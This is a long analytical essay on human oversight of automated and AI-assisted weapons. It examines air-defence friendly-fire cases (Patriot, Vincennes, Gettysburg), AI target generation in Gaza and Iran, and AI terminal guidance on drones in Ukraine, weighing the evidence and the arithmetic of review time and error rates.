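An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight, which Patriot operators can do. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the accident to operators at two Patriot batteries.

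The officer had authority over the launchers but either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. Because of the standby rule, a routine instruction to prepare also gave permission to fire. The rule, introduced as a safeguard after one accident, contributed to the next even though it added a human decision.

The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission from another headquarters. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, but luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

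### How far to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot might not have been able to make some of those interceptions in semi-automatic operation.

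But those nine missiles arrived during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot fired at eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore 18 per cent of its targets, but it fired on only about one coalition sortie in 20,500. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a worrying share of alarms will be false even if the system very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. With the same software, every alarm would have been false if Iraq had fired no missiles.

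To decide how far to trust an alarm, a crew needs to know how good the software is, how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire. However, the Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

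In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's research into that question, concluded that nobody should expect people to stay vigilant while watching a machine that is nearly always right. Laboratory studies of automation bias are consistent with his conclusion, but Patriot crews were also instructed to trust the machine.

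Training made the problem worse. After the 1991 war the Army shortened Patriot training and used less experienced crews. It taught them to carry out drills by rote, which did little to prepare them for an ambiguous track. Bainbridge had warned of the same lack of practice among industrial operators. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if regulations require human control and somebody sits at the console.

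By 2017 the Army was teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications and giving them exercises based on the 2003 accidents. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar mistakes continued in tests of new software when events departed from the script.

Ding doubts that better crews could have reduced the risk much, because the software's faults left them too little time and information. He puts more weight on how the Army bought the system. Developers fixed the requirements at the start and let soldiers try the product only near the end, when changes were expensive. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises.

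These explanations are compatible. Training could not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado a working data link, but knowing about that particular fault would have given them a reason to wait.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. This was the worst of the air-defence accidents considered here, and a person made the shot. Requiring a person to fire every shot, as the Patriot accidents might suggest, would therefore not have prevented it.

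Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles. The system's tapes recorded the airliner's movements and which buttons operators in key positions pressed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with what the crew remembered.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator briefly picked up a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The IFF equipment did not track moving targets automatically, so it may still have been pointing at the airfield and picked up another aircraft's signal. After that, most of the air-defence team treated the airliner as an F-14. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

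Captain Will Rogers obtained permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, an operator reported that it was descending. The tapes show that it climbed throughout the flight. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed on the report without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the correct altitude. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key himself.

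About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided, but he was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Investigators could not fully explain why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misread evidence to fit the attack they expect. Ding finds information overload and poor displays a more convincing explanation. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and the consoles had no indicator of whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed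 Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the mid-1970s.

Another possible cause is that Aegis changed the number it used to identify the airliner and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the American aircraft, which was descending. If that happened, an alert about the change might have prevented the confusion.

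The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending rapidly "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft could have attacked even from its true altitude and was still approaching without answering. If Crowe was right, a clearer display might not have saved the airliner.

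The crew of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. So people could reach the right answer in the time available, though Sides was about 18 miles away and, unlike Vincennes, was not fighting gunboats.

Rogers had both the authority to decide whether to fire and direct control of the missiles. But he did not have an accurate picture of the situation, and requiring his approval did not give him one. Crowe concluded that nobody aboard was culpable.

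### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, a similar mistake happened aboard another Aegis cruiser. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was running air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

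The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people aboard the cruiser had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Houthis had fired drones and missiles at the group that night, sooner than the crew expected. The ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know it was not working.

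Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A missing IFF reply would have been some evidence of an enemy if the system had been working, but because it was broken, a missing reply was almost no evidence at all. The crew therefore needed to know the state of the equipment as well as what was on the screen.

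A call came over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order the crew to cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a quick order might have prevented the second launch but probably not the first. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy also blames the engagement on a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" (broadly, colleagues speaking up firmly when something looks wrong) aboard the cruiser. Gettysburg had spent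 only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

### The cases compared

| Case | Mode | Time available | Source of the error | Could a human have stopped it? | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain turned the firing key | About 4 minutes after he learned of the threat; under 1 minute at the end | Wrong IFF match; crew reported a descent while the data showed a climb | Yes, with an accurate picture | Reviewers recommended clearer displays |
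| Tornado, 2003 | Mode not stated; crew launched the missile | About 1 minute | Broad software criteria; no IFF reply | Yes, by waiting, though they had little reason to | Launchers on standby; British plans for IFF checks in flight and better cockpit warnings |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Not stated | False missile track; officer misjudged the effect of an order | Yes, by leaving launchers on standby, or perhaps by aborting the missile | Air Force took over authority to fire; Army revised training |
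| F/A-18, 2024 | Mode not stated; captain decided to engage | Not stated | Jets taken for missiles; IFF and data-link faults | Yes, at several levels | Over $55 million of Aegis software fixes; 15 training initiatives |

A human could have prevented each of these accidents, but needed different help each time. A slower procedure might have saved the Tornado. The officer in the second Patriot case already had an extra step but needed to understand what it did. The two captains needed better information, and more time would have helped them only if somebody had used it to check the information they had.

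Changes made after an accident can also reduce one risk while increasing another. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at, and Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but left troops more exposed to ballistic missiles.

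In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software caused a battery to miss a Scud that struck an American barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 killed three people. A comparison should count both missed missiles and wrongful shots, because leaving out either would bias the choice between caution and automatic fire.

### Accidents without a denominator

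Investigators study the cases in which supervision failed, so their reports can show how it fails but not how often. Suppose one group of operators faces 20 false targets and rejects 18, while another faces two and rejects neither. If every false target they accept leads to an accident, investigators will find two accidents in each group, even though the first stopped 90 per cent of the mistakes and the second stopped none.

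Few records exist of successful vetoes. The Register (2004) quotes someone who remembered a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through a door and shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If the warning prevented a launch, it is known only from this anecdote. The Vincennes investigation mentions in passing that another warship, USS Halsey, had warned away an Iranian F-14 the day before. Investigators recorded the third jet that Gettysburg targeted because they were already looking into the other two.

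A proper count might include other ships that shared Gettysburg's faults. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board". Other crews may have coped with it through good judgement, or they may never have had a friendly jet in the wrong place, and an inquiry into one ship cannot determine which.

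Vincennes killed 290 people because its target was an airliner, whereas the Patriots hit military jets carrying one or two. The difference in death tolls is therefore not evidence that human approval is worse than automatic fire, but the Vincennes case does show that human approval is not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The inquiries may also overstate the role of the people at the controls. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. He argues that the military officers who usually staff such boards tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. A congressional audit is a useful check because it drew on interviews from before the shootdown, which hindsight could not have shaped. The auditors found that Aegis crews could often deduce the direction, timing and type of threat in tests, which made the tests a poor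 guide to how crews would cope with an unexpected aircraft.

Armed forces could produce better evidence from equipment they already have. The Vincennes tapes recorded the aircraft's true path and the actions of the operators tracking it. If navies examined similar recordings from uneventful patrols, they could measure how often and how quickly crews questioned a wrong classification, and how often they rejected a correct one.

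## Wartime use of AI to choose targets: Gaza and Iran

In a bombing campaign, staff build a list of targets and officers approve strikes from it, sometimes long before an aircraft takes off, whereas air-defence crews react to whatever appears on their screens. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software to help build such lists, and both say that people decide what to attack. Officials have published few details of how this works, so much of the evidence comes from insiders who spoke anonymously.

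### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has acknowledged a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", which mainly recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the military described it on its website as a way to produce targets quickly, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. A high match rate could mean that the software was accurate or that people had stopped disagreeing with it.

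Aviv Kochavi, who headed Israel's military until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine produced 100 a day in the fighting of May 2021. That is a 730-fold increase in the rate. He said Israel attacked about half of the machine's targets, but his figures do not show how many of the targets were correct.

Lavender identifies people instead of buildings. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the software used surveillance data to learn what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Anyone above a cut-off became a suspected fighter. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by a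 general whom Abraham identified as the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, suggests clues that such a system could use, such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, which many civilians also do.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Staff manually checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 per cent were linked to the armed groups. After that, officers could adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described the job as "a stamp of approval". Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, and they often had him bombed there. They could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter.

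37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked. If the sample's error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. But an officer told Abraham that the total kept changing with the cut-off, and the error rate would have changed too. The check also compared the software's answers with what Israeli intelligence believed about each person, which could be wrong.

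The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, which published the officers' claims on the same day. The military said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

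The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that combines sources and ranks people could fit both descriptions. The disagreement over review is factual, and the available evidence is incomplete. A rule requiring independent checks doesn't prove that analysts carried them out, and the six officers' accounts can't establish what happened in units where they did not serve. Records of how long analysts kept each file open and how many names they rejected could resolve much of the disagreement over review, but the military has not released any.

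Later reporting supports some of what Abraham's six sources said, including their claim about permitted civilian deaths. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Commanders, not the software, set this limit. The military used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, then adopted an unproven method of finding new ones that relied heavily on AI. It acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its conduct was lawful.

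In February 2025 the Associated Press reported a translation error that a person did catch. An Israeli intelligence officer said a translation program had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, which can refer to a payment or to the grip of a rocket launcher. The person checking the translation missed the error, but the officer happened to be there and noticed it. Otherwise, people who had only talked about payments might have ended up on target lists. This is one anonymous officer's account, so it doesn't show how often others caught such mistakes.

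Leaked Israeli intelligence data, which the Guardian and +972 reported in August 2025, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up roughly 17 per cent of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they leave out fighters Israel could not name and do not show which deaths followed from a machine's recommendation.

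### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States has been more open about using AI, though it has released little about how officers reviewed targets. Its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israel's. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools were sifting data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not identify the tools. At a Pentagon briefing in April, Cooper said that "humans are always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

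Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven Smart System on 12 March at a conference held by its maker, Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises his account. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested weapons and a line of attack. Commanders could go from identifying a target to ordering a strike by clicking on one screen, where they had previously consulted eight or nine systems. Since 2017 Maven's role had expanded from flagging objects in drone footage to nearly the whole targeting cycle.

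Reports differ on the role language models played. Klare writes that in late 2024 the Pentagon combined Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders could then ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists after each round of strikes. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role, in which Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a report that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may be compatible, because a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

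Anthropic has since lost this work after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the transfer to other companies' models. Maven itself continues to spread, and more than 100,000 personnel now use it, as Harper (2026) reported in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

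American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By 11 March, he put the total above 5,500. The White House reported more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

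AI may have helped sustain that pace, but the totals don't show how much, because they count the targets that forces hit rather than those that software proposed. Planners had also presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, went further in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, predicting that people would remember the campaign as the first large one "really driven" by AI.

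| Evidence on AI in the campaign | Grade | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper's statements | Official, named | Which tools staff used, how long each decision took, how many proposals people rejected |
| Stanley's account of Maven | Official, named, speaking at the supplier's event | Whether Maven proposed any particular target |
| The New York Times on Claude | Major news organisation, citing unnamed officials on the inquiry | How often officers accepted the points of interest |
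| The Decoder on the first day | Second-hand press report | Whether forces struck those 1,000 targets, or who checked them |
| Sankar's prediction | Supplier, named | How the campaign would have gone without the software |

Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in early 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first such public statement by the US military, which later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes. The public record for the later operation in Iran shows that AI was part of the targeting process but does not link it to a specific strike.

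### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first morning. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. A US official told the Associated Press that an American analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike. That finding did not reach the people who prepared the targets.

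CNN's anonymous sources described a more deliberate failure. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, they had the information and authority they needed to stop and check.

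It remains unclear whether AI helped put the school on the list. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Central Command would not comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Klare calls AI's role unclear, yet describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision.

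Maven helped to plan the campaign, so it may well have processed the target at some stage, but that would not make it the cause of the mistake. The anonymous officials who say the software was not to blame may want to protect a programme that the Pentagon is expanding. Without the target's file, outsiders cannot tell whether a person or software first proposed the target, or what the approving officer saw.

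In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike in the city of Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility.

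*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Reuters, 2026) reports the mission's finding that American forces relied on insufficiently verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the school. The mission said they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. American accounts instead describe an outdated file, though both explanations could be true. The mission's members put their names to these findings, but their interviews with 73 people inside and outside Iran are better evidence of what happened in Minab than of what software did in an American headquarters.

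The Pentagon could answer more of these questions but has been slow to publish its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command still had it in July. By then nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, though an official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace it. In October the Pentagon reportedly planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

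Staff cuts may also have mattered. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped its work updating lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the separate office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began. This doesn't establish that more staff would have saved the school, but the cuts and unfilled posts left fewer people whose job was to look for such problems.

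The target's file lacked information that its reviewers needed. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor reports that a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. An officer could have studied the outdated file for an hour and still approved the strike. The captain of the Vincennes was in a similar position.

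### When review becomes the bottleneck

Checking a proposed target takes time even when the file on it is good. If software proposes 1,000 targets, reviewing each one for 30 minutes takes 500 staff hours, or a ten-hour shift for 50 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in under 6 hours.

A headquarters cannot usually find 50 trained reviewers overnight. If its staff is fixed and it has to get through the whole list, then

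time per target = reviewers × hours worked ÷ number of targets.

Twenty people working ten hours provide 200 staff hours, or 30 minutes for each of 400 targets, 12 minutes for each of 1,000, or 2.4 minutes for each of 5,000. A longer list and a deadline are enough to make their work careless, even if nobody orders it.

Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year suggests that finding targets used to be the slow part. *The Human-Machine Team* described people as a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. Software removes the first bottleneck, which leaves people with more targets to approve. Commanders can then add reviewers, leave some targets unstruck or shorten the review. Shortening the review is the easiest way to keep up the pace without more staff.

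Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 of them if they spend 30 minutes on each target but only 10 if they spend 20 seconds. With these invented catch rates, the slower review prevents 70 more wrongful strikes and takes about 494 more hours, or roughly seven hours per strike prevented. That seems a small amount of extra work in a campaign of air strikes. But the benefit depends on reviewers having something to check against. For a target like the school, 30 minutes with the same old file might be no better than 20 seconds.

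The cut-off that people choose beforehand can matter more than either kind of review. Suppose software scores 500,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. With a strict cut-off, it flags 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, or 6,000 fighters and 490 civilians. With a looser cut-off, the same software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else, or 9,000 fighters and 4,900 civilians. The share of wrong names rises from about 8 to 35 per cent. Even a low error rate can produce many wrong names because real targets are a small minority, as with Patriot's alarms in 2003.

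Commanders also decide in advance how many civilian deaths to accept, which ranks of fighter are worth a strike, and how old intelligence can be before someone must recheck it. In Gaza, the order of 7 October 2023 changed the limit on civilian deaths for thousands of possible strikes at once. In Iran, according to CNN, senior commanders waived a warning about old data before individual targets came up for approval.

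An officer who approves a single strike has authority over it and may have to answer for it, but has little control over the target list as a whole if someone else has set the cut-off for inclusion, the limit on civilian deaths and the time for review. Investigators who question only that officer would miss the decisions that shaped most of the outcome.

### The case for using the software

Armed forces argue that AI can make review more careful. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Bloomberg (reprinted in Jewish World Review) that AI screened incoming data first so that analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification. A person cannot read every intercepted message or compare every satellite image, so some useful evidence, including evidence that a target is civilian, will go unseen unless software finds it.

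People also make terrible targeting mistakes without the latest software. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten, seven of them children. Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike to these two and blames the Pentagon more than AI. Without AI, targets in the first days of a war may be chosen by tired analysts using old maps.

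Automated checks might have caught the mistake in Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to examine. A program could check all 1,000 targets equally thoroughly. But CNN's sources say that commanders had already bypassed warnings about outdated data. Another warning would help only if the strike could not proceed until someone had resolved it.

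Whether the software improves checks depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to assemble a target's file and 30 minutes to verify it, and the software cuts the assembly to five minutes. In the same two and a half hours, the analyst could verify one target for 145 minutes, four targets for 30 minutes each, or 28 targets for 20 seconds each. The first two options support Hawkins's argument, while the third fits what the officer told +972 about Lavender.

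Speed can also protect people. Software that watches many sensors at once might spot a missile launcher preparing to fire in time to destroy it or warn the people it threatens. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that by 10 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the start of the campaign and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent, DefenseScoop reports. Those figures are consistent with the claim that fast targeting saved lives, but thousands of strikes would probably have reduced Iran's attacks whoever chose the targets, and Iran may also have been saving its weapons.

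Public evidence on accuracy is limited and old. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Air Force Times repeated those figures in 2026, but they come from Pentagon data published in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. The figures also measure whether software can recognise an object, such as a lorry, and even perfect recognition would not have revealed who was inside the building in Minab.

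A fair test would compare similar strikes planned with and without the software, and count both wrongful attacks and the threats each method missed. It would also have to account for the pace of strikes. If software halved the error rate per strike but led a force to carry out four times as many strikes, the number of wrongful strikes would double.

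## Wartime use of drones that finish an attack alone: Ukraine and Russia

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, much of the software is inside the weapon, whereas the disputed software in Gaza and Iran was used at headquarters before anyone launched a weapon. Both armies use terminal guidance, which is software that steers a munition to its target over the last stretch of flight without an operator's input. They use it mostly on cheap drones and mostly against targets that a person has picked. A much smaller number of drones appear to pick their own targets.

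### Why jamming favours autonomy

A typical attack drone in this war is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the video through goggles and steers it into the target. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so an enemy can defeat the drone by flooding those frequencies with noise. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that jammers became standard around bunkers and artillery positions and also appeared on tanks and other expensive equipment. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official said that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

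Soldiers put jammers next to the things they want to protect, so pilots tend to lose contact just as they close in. Hills and the curve of the earth can also block the signal when a drone is far away or flying low. Terminal guidance avoids both problems because it needs only the camera and computer on board. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

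Both sides also face disrupted satellite navigation. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones can find their way by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This software handles navigation and does not change who chooses the target.

### An attack near Borysivka

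In 2025 a Ukrainian surveillance drone recorded signs that a Russian drone team had moved into warehouses near the village of Borysivka. A pilot tried twice to hit the warehouses with ordinary drones, but jamming stopped both. A pilot called Lipa then took over with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Lipa flew the Bumblebee high over the warehouses and pointed its camera at one building. His navigator, Bober, compared the image with a digital map and agreed it was the target. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch that gave the software control. As the drone descended, it lost its link to the two men. The software kept the building in view and corrected the heading and speed until the drone hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the strike, but The New York Times could not establish whether it had hurt anyone.

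People found, identified and selected the target, and the software carried out only the final part of the attack. Under the American directive's definitions, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. Lipa had chosen to make the strike, so it remained under his authority, but he could no longer control the drone after the link failed.

Some of this software follows a target without identifying what it is. In the Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, the software tracks an object that moves and stands out from its background, but does not classify it as a tank or a bus, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. If the operator locks on to a bus by mistake, the drone will not correct the error.

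### Thirty-six seconds

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 36 seconds to reach a target it locks on to from 1 kilometre away, and about 72 seconds from 2 kilometres. If the link fails at the moment of lock-on, nobody can call off the strike during that time.

Real systems cover a similar range. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called Underdog that adds terminal guidance to other makers' drones. Early versions worked from 400 metres from the target, about 14 seconds of flight at the same speed. By summer 2025, newer versions worked from 2,000 metres. The longer range made jamming much less useful to the defender, but it also let a drone fly up to five times as long without human control.

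These are maximum times. If the link lasts until the drone is 300 metres away, the operator loses control for only the last 11 seconds. In a NORDA test with an unarmed drone, the pilot twice let the software steer it into a dive at a car and took back control just before impact. Effective jamming would block the command to take back control.

In 36 seconds, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 500. A civilian could reach the target, or the target could drive into a crowd. A soldier might climb out of a lorry with raised hands, but software that tracks contrast and movement would not recognise the surrender. The drone's crew might learn by radio that the lorry belongs to their own side.

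The software can also lose the correct target after locking on to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The same error could have sent the drone into an occupied car.

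A pilot who locks the drone onto a target early must also decide to attack from a less detailed image. With the same camera, an object 2 kilometres away appears one-fifth as wide as it does at 400 metres. The view is clearest in the last few seconds before impact, when a pilot who is still steering may still have time to turn the drone away, but a pilot who has lost the link cannot see it.

An artillery shell can take as long to land as a locked drone, and no gunner can recall it. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts even want to require AI on future weapons, because ordinary shells and unguided bombs fall without any view of what they will hit. But shells and locked drones fail in different ways. A shell lands near where the gunner aimed, whoever is there by then, while a locked drone follows its target. Following a lorry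 is safer if it drives away from a crowd and more dangerous if it drives towards one.

### Drones on a cable

Drones can also avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The drone unwinds the thin cable as it flies, sending video and receiving commands through it. While the cable remains intact, the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact, which restores human control over those 36 seconds.

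For a time, fibre-optic drones were more successful than AI drones. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that both sides had struggled with AI drones in 2024 and early 2025 and had turned to making more fibre-optic ones. One Ukrainian pilot, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that did badly against a vehicle on rough ground, and expected the use of fibre-optic drones to spread.

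AI guidance has spread a great deal since then. Trench Art, a military news site, dates its large-scale use on short-range Ukrainian drones to 2025 and on medium-range ones to 2026. Cable has drawbacks that better software does not. CSIS notes that cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight.

A cable also removes only one of the reasons for autonomy. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets, and a fibre-optic drone still needs a skilled pilot within reach of its cable. In *Ukranian Drones*, a reprint of the full New York Times article, a soldier who flies Bumblebees says that early versions required a professional pilot but that a beginner can now manage.

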